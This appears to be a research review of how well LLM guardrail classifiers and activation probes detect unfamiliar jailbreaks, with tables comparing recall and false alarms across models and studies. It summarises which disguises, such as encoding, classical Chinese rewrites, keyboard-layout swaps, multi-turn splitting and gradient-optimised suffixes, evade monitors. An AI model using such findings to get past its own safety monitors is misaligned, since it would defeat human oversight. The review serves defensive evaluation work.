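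Every prompt was harmful, so the mix of harmful and harmless prompts could not have affected the results. The drops are also too large to be explained by chance, since the 95% Wilson interval for the lowest figure runs from 7% to 20%. The test therefore shows that the form of an attack matters a great deal. But Yang and colleagues did not report the guardrail's false alarms, and they ran this test on only one guardrail, so we cannot tell whether guardrails with better public scores lose as much.

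Detection also varies widely among well-known attacks. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard let through 3% of attacks with a machine-optimised suffix and 21% of those evolved by a genetic algorithm. All three guardrails tested let through at least 98.5% of one family of attacks that spread the request over several messages. Even with no guardrail, only about 16% of these attacks succeeded, so some of the conversations may have contained little to detect. Wang and colleagues argue that guardrails lack universality partly because developers often tailor them to particular scenarios and types of attack.

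A small change to an attack is sometimes enough to get it past a guardrail. Oblakov and colleagues trained an early version of their guardrail on Russian text typed in the wrong keyboard layout. Their test used different substitutions for a few letters, and the guardrail missed 67.5% of the harmful requests in that form. After they matched the substitutions and rebalanced the training data, it missed 12.5%. They made both changes at once, so we don't know how much each contributed.

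Unfamiliar data can also cause false alarms. The same developers set aside 156 Russian attack prompts, each with a reply, until the guardrail was finished. It then caught 91% of the attacks, in line with earlier tests, but flagged 40 of the 71 harmless replies (56%), compared with 4% on the main Russian development set. Many of the new replies continued a role-play without anything harmful in them, a style the guardrail apparently misclassified as harmful.

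*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) gives examples from live use. The security company Sangfor deployed a guardrail at the end of March 2026, and by the end of June its researchers had picked out six kinds of threat that were getting past it. Three were new in form, such as requests rewritten in classical Chinese. The others were harmful topics that the guardrail had not covered, such as help with gambling. Because the researchers selected these cases, we can't use them to estimate how often the guardrail failed.

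### Repeating the line test with more guardrails

Two 2026 studies include enough guardrails to repeat the line test, although their researchers had other aims. Oblakov and colleagues compared fifteen guardrails with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. One of their benchmarks, S-Eval, contains plainly worded harmful requests and versions of the same requests rewritten with ten types of attack.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eighteen guardrails on prompts, final responses and reasoning traces (the intermediate steps some models write out before answering). It also reported separate scores for prompts in which an attacker had encoded the request.

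The correlations below are again this reference's own calculations from the published scores. They omit the probit conversion because several guardrails scored zero on the encoded prompts, and the probit of zero is undefined.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Measure | Guardrails | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young's public prompts | Young's new prompts | Accuracy | 9 | 0.21 | −0.5 to 0.8 |
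| S-Eval, plain requests | S-Eval, attacks | Recall | 15 | 0.81 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Aegis-2.0 prompts | Disguised Russian requests | F1 | 15 | 0.31 | −0.3 to 0.7 |
| All prompts in TRACE | Reasoning traces | F1 | 18 | 0.87 | 0.7 to 0.95 |
| All prompts in TRACE | Encoded prompts | F1 | 18 | −0.21 | −0.6 to 0.3 |

The intervals treat the guardrails as independent. Several share a base model or training data, so the real uncertainty is greater.

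S-Eval comes closest to the lines seen on image benchmarks, but three guardrails need separate treatment. Two are versions of YuFeng-XGuard, whose developers include some of S-Eval's creators. The third is Oblakov and colleagues' own guardrail, whose training data contained some of S-Eval's jailbreak templates.

For the other twelve classifiers, the correlation on the probit scale is 0.90, and recall on the attacks is typically within about 4 points of the fitted line. Recall is 25 and 26 points above that line for the two YuFeng-XGuard models, and 17 points above for Oblakov and colleagues' guardrail.

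Those are large values of effective robustness, but they probably reflect training on similar attacks. The copied templates account for only about 2 of Oblakov and colleagues' 17 points, but their training data also included more than 19,000 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates from other sources, so it may have contained attacks similar to S-Eval's in different wording.

Differences in threshold could account for much of the good fit among the twelve. Both halves of S-Eval contain only harmful prompts, so a guardrail that flags more of everything will do better on both.

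The Aegis-2.0 scores are less useful because they are so similar. Twelve of the fifteen guardrails have F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.87 on Aegis-2.0, but the same twelve range from 0.70 to 0.89 on the disguised Russian requests. Their Aegis scores are therefore a poor guide to how each one handles that kind of disguise.

In Wu and colleagues' results, a guardrail's performance on prompts is a good guide to its performance on reasoning traces, but WildGuard is an exception. Its F1 score (multiplied by 100) fell from 86.4 on prompts to 59.6 on reasoning traces, while the three guardrails closest to it on prompts scored between 72 and 80 on the traces.

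The relationship disappears for encoded prompts. PolyGuard-8B had the highest overall F1 score, 91.2, but scored only 4.6 on encoded prompts. The highest score on encoded prompts was 55, and many of the better scores may not show that a model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Both ShieldGemma models, for example, scored exactly 47.3, which suggests that they flagged every encoded prompt.

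If they did, only about 31% of those prompts were labeled "unsafe", even though Wu and colleagues took them from a collection of unsafe prompts. Three language models chose the labels by vote and may not have decoded every request. The test is good evidence that guardrails handle encoded text inconsistently, but weaker evidence about which ones handle it best.

### Guardrails compared with general-purpose models

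If fine-tuning makes guardrails somewhat less robust, general-purpose language models should do better on unfamiliar attacks, and some comparisons support this. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) reports that commercial guardrails recognised some known jailbreaks but sometimes caught almost none of the harmful questions that were asked directly or in encoded form. Simply asking a general-purpose model whether the question was harmful worked much better.

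Guardrails did better in *BELLS-O* (2026). The best of them matched the best general-purpose models on ordinary harmful content, with both detecting 93–96%. In three of the four jailbreak datasets, the median general-purpose model caught more attacks than the median guardrail did, and general-purpose models also had the lower median rate of false alarms. We would expect this pattern if general-purpose models had greater effective robustness, but the two groups also differ in size and training, and the closed frontier models cost ten to a hundred times as much to run.

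General-purpose models also beat guardrails on records of AI agents using tools. *AgentDoG* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma caught fewer than 10% of the unsafe cases. Developers had trained many of these guardrails on single prompts or short conversations, so both the format and the task differed from the training data.

A change of task can look like a failure to generalise. In *GuardNet* (2026), a detector with 184 million parameters had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on the behaviours listed in JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorisation. However, the detector's developers built it to find prompt injections, which try to override an AI system's instructions, and the JailbreakBench behaviours are plainly worded requests. The detector may have missed them because they contained no injection.

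### Do smaller guardrails generalise better?

Young tested two sizes of the same guardrail version in two model families, and the smaller model was more accurate overall in both. ShieldGemma-2B scored 62.4% and ShieldGemma-9B 54.7%, while LlamaGuard-3-1B scored 59.9% and LlamaGuard-3-8B 48.4%. Young suggests that larger guardrails may memorise benchmark patterns instead of learning to recognise harm. But memorising should help on public prompts, where both larger models scored lower than the smaller ones. On the new prompts, ShieldGemma-9B scored slightly higher than ShieldGemma-2B, at 29.7% against 27.6%.

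The LlamaGuard models seem to differ more in their thresholds. The 1B model caught 58% of all harmful prompts but wrongly flagged 36% of harmless ones, while the 8B model caught 22% and wrongly flagged 3%. If harmful and harmless scores follow normal curves of equal width, their means are about 0.55 standard deviations apart for the 1B model and 1.15 for the 8B model. The larger model may therefore separate harmful from harmless prompts better, even though it flags far fewer prompts.

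For ShieldGemma, the same calculation gives 1.45 for the 2B model and 1.28 for the 9B model, which slightly favors the 2B model. Instruction wording mattered more than size. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven prompt templates.

Wu and colleagues found the opposite order in both families. On prompts, LlamaGuard-3 scored 73.1 with 8 billion parameters and 48.4 with 1 billion, and ShieldGemma scored 60.5 with 9 billion and 49.4 with 2 billion. ShieldGemma passed about 95% of harmless prompts in Young's test but wrongly flagged many in Wu and colleagues'. Because results differ so much between the studies, Young's two pairs are not good evidence that smaller guardrails generalise better.

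Qwen3Guard provides better evidence that size can help. In Oblakov and colleagues' tests, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised its F1 score only from 0.85 to 0.86 on Aegis-2.0, but from 0.81 to 0.89 on disguised Russian requests. On the Russian requests, the false-positive rate fell from 12% to 5% and the share of harmful requests missed fell from 21% to 15%. Changing the threshold alone would have lowered one of these error rates but raised the other.

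The benefit was less clear on S-Eval's attacks. Qwen3Guard's recall rose from 61% to 68%, but the 8B model was only about 4 points above the line, which is within the usual scatter. The small and large versions of YuFeng-XGuard both caught 95% of the attacks.

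## Do larger classifiers and more training data help against unfamiliar attacks?

Larger classifiers usually catch more unfamiliar attacks than smaller ones trained the same way, and more training data helps too. Much of this gain comes with better detection of familiar attacks, so it is weaker evidence of extra robustness than it first appears. Size seems to help most when a familiar kind of harm is disguised in a new way. When the harm itself is new to the classifier, adding new kinds of examples to the training data has helped more than increasing size, which has helped little.

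### Five sizes of the same classifier

In the most direct experiment, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned classifiers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same training settings and amount of data for each. They also fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on subsets of the training data of different sizes. In a third experiment, they varied how many transformations, such as translation, they applied to the training examples.

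The held-out test contained 5,681 attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. These attempts used techniques absent from the training data, including entirely new jailbreaks and some designed to get past classifiers. Sharma and colleagues compared recall at fixed limits on false positives, so a larger classifier could not score better just by flagging more inputs.

Recall rose with classifier size, the amount of training data and, in general, the number of transformations. Larger input classifiers, which read the user's prompt, also had smaller gaps between familiar and held-out attacks. The results are graphed but not tabulated, so the direction of each trend is clearer than its size.

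Output classifiers, which read the model's answer, did better on the "out-of-distribution" attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. The held-out techniques changed the prompts, but the answers may still have resembled those in the training data. Some of the techniques also made the guarded model less capable, and its garbled answers may have looked suspicious. The result is poor evidence that output classifiers generalise better, because the shift was mostly in the prompts, which input classifiers read.

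Larger classifiers also did better on unfamiliar harmless text. The Haiku classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, which has much harder science questions. When Sharma and colleagues held recall on attacks at 20%, larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on both sets, which suggests they were better at separating dangerous chemistry from ordinary chemistry.

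The human red-teaming exercise tested only one system, a prototype, so it cannot measure the effect of scale. About 183 active participants submitted 113 reports, and none of the reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product. A later version with smaller classifiers had a false-positive rate of about 1.7% and blocked more of a sample of these attacks than the prototype did, though participants had aimed the attacks at the prototype.

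### Did the gap shrink more than expected?

The gap between recall on familiar and held-out attacks is smaller for larger input classifiers, but this could be because recall on held-out attacks rises with recall on familiar ones in classifiers of any size. Testing whether size has a further effect would require measuring each classifier's recall on both kinds of attack at the same false-positive rate, then comparing the larger classifiers with a baseline line fitted to small classifiers trained on different fractions of the data.

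The number of independent attacks matters too. The 5,681 attempts all concern the same ten questions and combine a limited set of techniques, so they contain less information than 5,681 unrelated attacks would.

### Six classifiers trained on the same data

A more recent study allows part of this test. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guardrail classifiers from three sizes of Qwen2.5 and three of Gemma 2. They trained all six on the same 85,164 labelled conversations, which deliberately excluded seven kinds of failure: jailbreaks, scheming, extreme sycophancy (flattery in place of truthful advice), attempts to control the user, insecure code, and two kinds of deception about software tools.

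The table gives recall in percent, with each threshold set to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations. The last column is an average over all seven unfamiliar sets, including the three on which no classifier caught more than 3.1%. (The averages that Feng and colleagues report are higher because they also include the familiar set.)

| Classifier | Familiar harm | Jailbreaks | Scheming | Sycophancy | Controlling advice | Average, seven unfamiliar sets |
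|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 83.9 | 12.4 | 35.8 | 40.6 | 60.8 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8 | 26.5 | 19.1 | 44.8 | 77.5 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.6 | 32.0 | 24.8 | 55.7 | 86.3 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.6 | 27.4 | 14.4 | 35.8 | 72.0 | 21.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 49.9 | 82.7 | 31.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.6 | 49.5 | 42.0 | 50.6 | 84.7 | 32.9 |

In both families, the largest classifier caught more unfamiliar harm than the smallest. But the gap between familiar and unfamiliar recall narrowed only slightly, from 62 to 60 points for Qwen and from 65 to 60 for Gemma.

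Feng and colleagues' results lie close to a straight line on the probit scale, although they did not fit one. The correlation between familiar recall and average unfamiliar recall is 0.94 (95% interval 0.5 to 0.99), and all six classifiers are within about 2 percentage points of the fitted line. The probit drop from familiar to average unfamiliar recall is 1.78 for the smallest Qwen classifier and 1.77 for the largest, and 1.90 and 1.89 for the corresponding Gemma classifiers. In both families, then, the largest classifier's average unfamiliar recall is almost exactly what a line of slope 1 through the smallest one predicts.

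The average combines very different results for different kinds of failure. On jailbreaks, the largest Qwen classifier's recall was about 15 points above a line of slope 1 through the smallest Qwen classifier's result, and the largest Gemma classifier's was about 10 points above the equivalent Gemma line. On scheming, the largest Qwen classifier was about 19 points below the line, because it caught less than the smallest one did. Every classifier caught 0.0% of the insecure code.

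These comparisons assume a slope of 1, which may be wrong for some test sets. On jailbreaks, the line through all six classifiers has a slope of about 2.5. If jailbreak recall normally rises that fast with familiar recall, the larger classifiers have no advantage on jailbreaks. Training small classifiers on fractions of the data would again show whether it does. The familiar test also has only 784 harmful conversations, so each familiar recall is uncertain by about ±2 points.

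Feng and colleagues also tested an alternative to a larger classifier, combining the smallest Qwen classifier with two detectors of unusual conversations. One measures how surprising the words are to a language model trained on the harmless conversations, and the other measures how far the classifier's activations are from those for harmless training data. The combination caught an average of 29.9% of the unfamiliar harm, slightly more than the 28.5% caught by the 32-billion-parameter classifier alone.

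However, these detectors can flag harmless inputs simply because they are unfamiliar. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma classifier, the same combination flagged 97.8% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the classifier alone flagged none. Adding only 20 Swahili conversations to the activation detector's training data cut the combination's false-positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6%.

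### Larger classifiers under direct attack

The attacks in those two experiments were fixed before the test. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) instead attacked each classifier separately. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, on tasks such as recognising spam and judging which of two chatbot conversations was less harmful. Their main attack, GCG, uses the classifier's gradients to search for ten tokens that change its answer when appended to a text. They measured how often this worked on texts the classifier had labelled correctly.

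Before training on attacks, larger classifiers were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

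Testing the classifiers on ordinary text would have revealed little about their differences in robustness, because nearly all of those differences were between classifiers with similar accuracy. The smallest and largest Pythia classifiers scored at least 98% and 99%, respectively, on ordinary spam messages.

Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training, repeatedly attacking a classifier and training it on the attacked texts. In each round, they added 200 new attacked texts to a pool, then trained the classifier on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, attack success fell from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved. Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds to become robust, but more computation overall, because each round required more.

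How well this defence carried over depended on the new attack:

| Training attack | Test attack | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| GCG at the end of the text | BEAST, a weaker attack, at the end | All sizes improved; no clear advantage for larger classifiers |
| GCG at the end | GCG inserted 90% of the way through | Larger classifiers kept most of their robustness; smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
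| GCG at the end | GCG at the beginning | No size was reliably robust |
| Random tokens at the end | GCG at the end | Small classifiers improved somewhat; larger ones benefited less |

Larger classifiers thus did better when the attack's position changed modestly, but not when it changed more. Howe and colleagues suggest that even bigger models might handle larger changes. That would fit the trend, but the test with the attack at the beginning of the text used only one training run for each size, and no classifier did well enough to show at what size improvement might start.

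### The cost of attack and defence

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time after different amounts of adversarial training. They plotted both quantities on logarithmic axes. A straight line on this graph has the form

attack computation = *c* · (defence computation)^*s*,

where *s* is the slope. If *s* is 1, doubling the defence doubles the cost of the attack. If *s* is 0.5, the defender has to quadruple the defence to double the cost of the attack, so when both sides quadruple their spending, the attacker has twice as much as necessary.

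For every classifier size that Howe and colleagues tested, attackers gained when both sides increased their compute at the same rate. They gained even more when the attack differed from the one used in training. However, for the same amount of defence compute, larger classifiers took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues conclude that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if they keep increasing both model size and adversarial training, but this requires the trend to continue well beyond the models in the experiment.

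*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed their public data using a preregistered method. For eight classifiers with up to 2.6 billion parameters, it estimated the computation and number of training examples needed to reduce GCG's success on spam to 10%. The computation grew as *N*^0.60, where *N* is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent, 0.42 to 0.78), and the number of examples fell as *N*^−0.42. A classifier ten times larger would therefore need about four times the computation but 38% of the examples.

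The computation needed for adversarial training also fell as a share of pretraining computation, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. But Howe and colleagues had trained the smaller classifiers for more rounds, with attacks that strengthened more slowly, which may have exaggerated how much computation small classifiers need for their defense. Among the four smallest classifiers, which shared one procedure, the exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

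### Why pairs of public guardrails disagree

Results for some public guardrails seem to contradict these findings, including the two pairs in which Young found the smaller model more accurate. But Wu and colleagues found that larger models did better within the same families. Comparisons of finished guardrails can disagree because the guardrails rarely differ only in size.

Results disagree partly because of differences in training. Sharma et al. and Feng et al. each kept the training data the same across classifier sizes, whereas a company may change the data, starting model or training settings between products. The starting model can matter a lot. Sharma et al. got their best classifiers from a model with only general pretraining. Starting from one already trained to be helpful and harmless gave worse results, probably because it had already learned a broader definition of harm that conflicted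 with the one they wanted to teach it.

Training every model size with the same settings may favour one size. Feng and colleagues found that their combinations of a classifier and detectors improved from Gemma 2B to 9B but got worse at 27B, and they suspect the largest model needed different settings. A study that tuned each size separately might find a larger benefit from scale.

The studies also disagree because they set thresholds differently. Both controlled experiments compared classifiers at a fixed false-positive rate, while Young compared each guardrail's default verdicts. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) shows that size can also affect the kind of error. It tested how guardrails that approve or block AI agents' actions changed their decisions when the requests were translated. Every significant loss of recall occurred in a model with fewer than 10 billion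 parameters. In models with 12 billion or more, every significant change was in false positives, typically toward blocking too much.

Some smaller guardrails also blocked too much, so this is only a tendency. But it means a test's mix of attacks and harmless cases can determine which size looks better.

The breadth of the task may matter as well. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers had to recognise one dangerous subject, and the held-out attacks changed how people asked about it. A larger model can use its greater knowledge of chemistry, languages and ciphers to recognise a disguised request. Public guardrails apply many rules that their developers interpret differently, and extra knowledge doesn't help a model predict which interpretation a test will use. It also doesn't help a model recognise that a new kind of behaviour counts as harmful, which may be why none of Feng and colleagues' classifiers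 flagged insecure code.

### More examples or more kinds of examples?

Sharma and colleagues' subsets mainly tested the effect of adding more examples of the same kinds. Their experiment with transformations came closer to testing variety, because it used a quarter of the usual training text and varied the number of techniques in it. More examples and more variety both helped, but it is hard to say which helped more without the underlying numbers.

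Comparisons of public guardrails can't isolate the effect of more training data. Wu and colleagues point out that Qwen3Guard-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B started from the same model, but YuFeng-XGuard was trained on 2.80 million examples, more than twice as many as Qwen3Guard. YuFeng-XGuard did better on both final responses and reasoning traces. The additional data may explain this, but the two developers also chose different examples and labels.

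Feng and colleagues tested variety more directly. For each of the seven unfamiliar sets, they trained a new classifier on the original data plus the other six sets, then tested it on the one left out. The six added sets increased the number of training conversations by only about 9% to 11%, so volume alone is unlikely to explain large gains. The table gives average recall in percent over the seven sets.

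| Classifier | Original training data | With six other kinds of failure added | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5 | 32.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0 | 39.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5 | 41.9 | 13.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4 | 36.7 | 15.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3 | 51.8 | 20.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9 | 50.0 | 17.1 |

In both families, the smallest classifier trained on the more varied data caught more unfamiliar harm than the largest one trained on the original data. Part of this gain comes from the two sets about tool deception, which resemble each other. Without them, the smallest Qwen classifier still caught 45%, compared with 40% for the largest, and the smallest and largest Gemma classifiers were about equal at 45%.

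The benefit was uneven. Recall on scheming rose by 34 to 58 points, while recall on insecure code never exceeded about 10%. Recall on controlling advice fell slightly for the smallest and largest Gemma classifiers.

Feng and colleagues conclude that variety in training data helps with only some kinds of failure, which is a more cautious view than these averages suggest. To test whether training one classifier on many kinds of failure does more than add up the benefits of each kind, they compared it with a group of classifiers, each trained on one additional kind. They counted a conversation as caught by the group if any member flagged it. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the single classifier caught 82% of scheming, compared with 58% for the group, but it caught fewer jailbreaks (61% against 69%).

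However, that comparison favours the group, because each of its six members could raise false alarms on a different 1% of harmless conversations. The group's false-positive rate could therefore be as high as 6%, while the single classifier's was 1%. At equal false-positive rates, varied training would probably compare better. It is still unclear whether varied training adds effective robustness, because Feng and colleagues do not report these classifiers' recall on familiar harm.

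Pham, Vu and colleagues (*UniGuard*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3Guard's 0.6-billion-parameter model on 1,000 safety cases, each presented in several formats, such as a single prompt, a long conversation, and a record of AI agents using tools. An additional training objective encouraged the model to represent different versions of the same case similarly. On six benchmarks of ordinary prompts and responses, the model's F1 score (multiplied by 100) fell by an average of only 0.35. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or rules, it rose by an average of 45.

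Scores on familiar data stayed the same while scores on unfamiliar data rose this much, so movement along a line relating the two cannot explain the gain. But F1 may exaggerate the improvement. The original model must have scored below 44 on two of the three benchmarks, and a model that flagged every case in a test set that was half unsafe would score 67. Some of the new model's gain may therefore come from flagging more cases. The training data also included agent records, so one of the three benchmarks had a new layout but not an entirely new format.

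PolicyGuard-4B, a narrower classifier with about seven times as many parameters, did well on the benchmark for the kind of policy violations it was trained to detect but failed on the agent records.

New kinds of training data help only if the classifier learns something relevant from them. When Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on random tokens, GCG attacks still often succeeded. In Canale's analysis, no classifier trained this way, whatever its size, brought the attack success rate down to the 10% target, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. Sharma and colleagues warn that low-quality attack examples can make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each example gets a harmful answer from an unguarded model.

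Varied harmless examples also help. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without synthetic harmless examples generated from a written list of permitted topics, keeping a fixed pool of other harmless text in both cases. The synthetic examples improved robustness by over 40%. They covered harmless chemistry, harmless text on other subjects, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, which these classifiers were supposed to let through. Leaving out any of these three groups reduced performance, especially for the output classifier. With better examples of what to allow, a classifier can use a lower threshold for the same number of false alarms, and so catch more unfamiliar attacks.

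## Do near-perfect probes stay accurate on unfamiliar data?

Probes with near-perfect accuracy on familiar data often fail on unfamiliar data. Some have caught almost none of the harmful requests in a new test set, even when the requests were plainly worded. Probes trained on more varied examples transfer much better, though they still miss many attacks when false alarms must be rare. Changing how a probe combines information from different tokens can also fix specific weaknesses, such as missing a short attack inside a very long prompt.

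### Fourteen probes on seven models

The clearest failures come from *False Sense of Security*, in which researchers trained probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe read the last layer's activations at the final token of the prompt. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones came from one of two public collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The researchers took at most 500 prompts from each dataset and held back a fifth for the in-distribution test.

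The out-of-distribution test used harmless instructions from the Dolly dataset and harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench. All figures in the table are percentages. The last column is for probes trained with ForbiddenQuestions, and the others are for probes trained with BeaverTailsEval.

| Watched model | ID accuracy | Dolly prompts wrongly flagged | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught | HarmBench caught (ForbiddenQuestions) |
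|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.6 | 15.4 | 34.2 | 29.5 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0 | 20.8 | 21.7 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 14.0 | 41.7 | 29.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 | 14.4 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.2 | 18.6 | 12.1 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.6 | 16.0 | 43.4 | 30.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 36.2 | 21.0 | 2.5 |

The HarmBench and AdvBench scores are recall at a single threshold, and a lower threshold would have caught more harmful prompts. The main problem, though, is that nine of the fourteen probes flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless instructions than of HarmBench's harmful requests. A probe that reliably scored harmful prompts higher than harmless ones would not do this at any threshold. With Dolly and HarmBench weighted equally, accuracy was between 45% and 58%, close to guessing.

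One possible reason is that a probe could separate the training data by learning to flag questions, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca of instructions. Such a probe would miss AdvBench's harmful prompts, which are instructions.

Probes on larger models did not do better. With BeaverTailsEval, recall on HarmBench fell from the smaller to the larger model in both Gemma (29.5% to 16.5%) and Llama (29.0% to 13.0%). Recall showed no steady trend across the Qwen models. A stricter threshold can't explain the two drops, because the probe on the larger Gemma model also flagged more of Dolly, and Llama's false alarms barely changed.

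The choice of test prompts probably doesn't explain them either. The percentages are consistent with a test of 200 HarmBench prompts, which would give 95% Wilson intervals of 24–36% for the smaller Gemma and 12–22% for the larger. But each model had only one probe per training set, and changing the training set lowered recall by 10 to 28.5 points. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, which may give a probe more misleading ways to separate the same 800 or so training prompts. The FIBS experiments in the next section use far more training prompts.

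These results also can't show whether size changed effective robustness, because the fourteen ID scores (98.8–100%) are too close together to fit a baseline.

### What had the probes learned?

The researchers ran three follow-up studies to find out which cues the probes used. In the first, they ran naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words or short runs of words, on the ID test. These scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. A classifier can therefore do well on the ID test without understanding the requests, although this doesn't prove that the probes relied on word counts.

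The next study used GPT-4o to make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their sentence pattern, such as by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". Probes that had scored at least 98.6% on the original data flagged 63–92% of these rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the AdvBench and HarmBench rewrites without changing their meaning, the probes flagged only 0–17% of them, so sentence pattern was evidently a strong cue.

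This is good evidence that the probes relied on phrasing, but it doesn't show how much they also relied on meaning. GPT-4o was told to use similar-sounding substitutes, so some rewrites may have been odd enough to confuse a better monitor. The study also had no matching test of harmful requests rephrased to keep their meaning. A probe that labelled every unfamiliar sentence pattern as harmless would have done well on the rephrased prompts.

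In the third study, the probes flagged 40–80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The researchers attribute this to the alarming words, but the example also has the same "How to" pattern as many harmful questions, so both cues may have contributed.

Other probe designs had similar problems. Probes on the first, middle and last layers caught 23–46% of AdvBench, and a small neural network misclassified the harmless rewrites about as often as a linear probe did.

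The monitored models could still identify the harmful prompts. When the researchers asked three of them to classify prompts, the models caught 96.5–99.5% of HarmBench and flagged at most 0.2% of the harmless instructions. Gemma 4B caught 98.5% when asked, while the probe on its activations caught 29.5%. HarmBench is public, so some of it may have been in the models' training data, but a gap this large suggests that the probes' training data, or the point at which they read the activations, limited them more than the models' ability to identify harm did.

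### Training on more varied data

A monitor trained on many harmful topics can still lose accuracy on unfamiliar data if the style of its training examples doesn't vary. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, using ten harmful prompts per kind from one dataset and ten harmless prompts from Alpaca. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data, but when combined into a single monitor, they averaged 65% on HarmBench and a set of maths problems.

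Training on many datasets helps more. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested probes on datasets left out of training. Its probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 43% of HarmBench when it read the last token of the user's message, and 65% when it read the last token of the template that follows. The probe on the same model in *False Sense of Security* caught 29% at best. Training on many datasets still did not close the gap between performance in cross-validation and on left-out datasets, and neither did standard remedies such as reweighting the training examples.

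David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, combined varied training with the idea of asking the model directly. After the user's message, they added a short instruction to begin the reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the activations at the end of this instruction, and the system then removed it and answered the user normally. They also left each test dataset out of training. The results for HarmBench were:

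| Watched model | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, with instruction | Recall at 1% false positives, no instruction | Recall at 1% false positives, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.91 | 24% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.89 | 0.93 | 31% | 47% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 17% | 62% |

Even without the added instruction, these probes usually ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. Their training data still included AdvBench, whose direct requests resemble HarmBench's, so the shift was probably milder than in the earlier study. Despite AUROCs above 0.9, the probes missed 38–55% of the harmful requests at the strict threshold.

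The wording of the instruction mattered most at that threshold. Asking Llama to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised AUROC on HarmBench to 0.90, almost as much as the real labels did, but recall fell to 4.5%. The real labels did not always help, and on one set of prompt injections they lowered the Qwen probe's recall from 14.9% to 0.5%.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) also report good transfer in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes detect conversations where a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples in a range of tones, lengths, languages and styles. To prevent the shortcuts reported in *False Sense of Security*, the researchers used a word-counting classifier to find and remove examples whose labels could be guessed from words such as "trivial".

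Researchers tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental health discussions and records of tool use. The best probes matched the AUROC of LLM monitors with about 8 to 12 billion parameters while using roughly a millionth of the computation. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best LLM. The test may have been easier than real use, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data and the researchers dropped cases it labelled ambiguous.

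Adding only 32 labelled examples from the intended setting also improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed a prompted model with 70 billion parameters.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Developers can't collect examples of every shift, and some are expensive to include in training. Kramár and colleagues faced this problem at Google DeepMind when they built probes to detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks.

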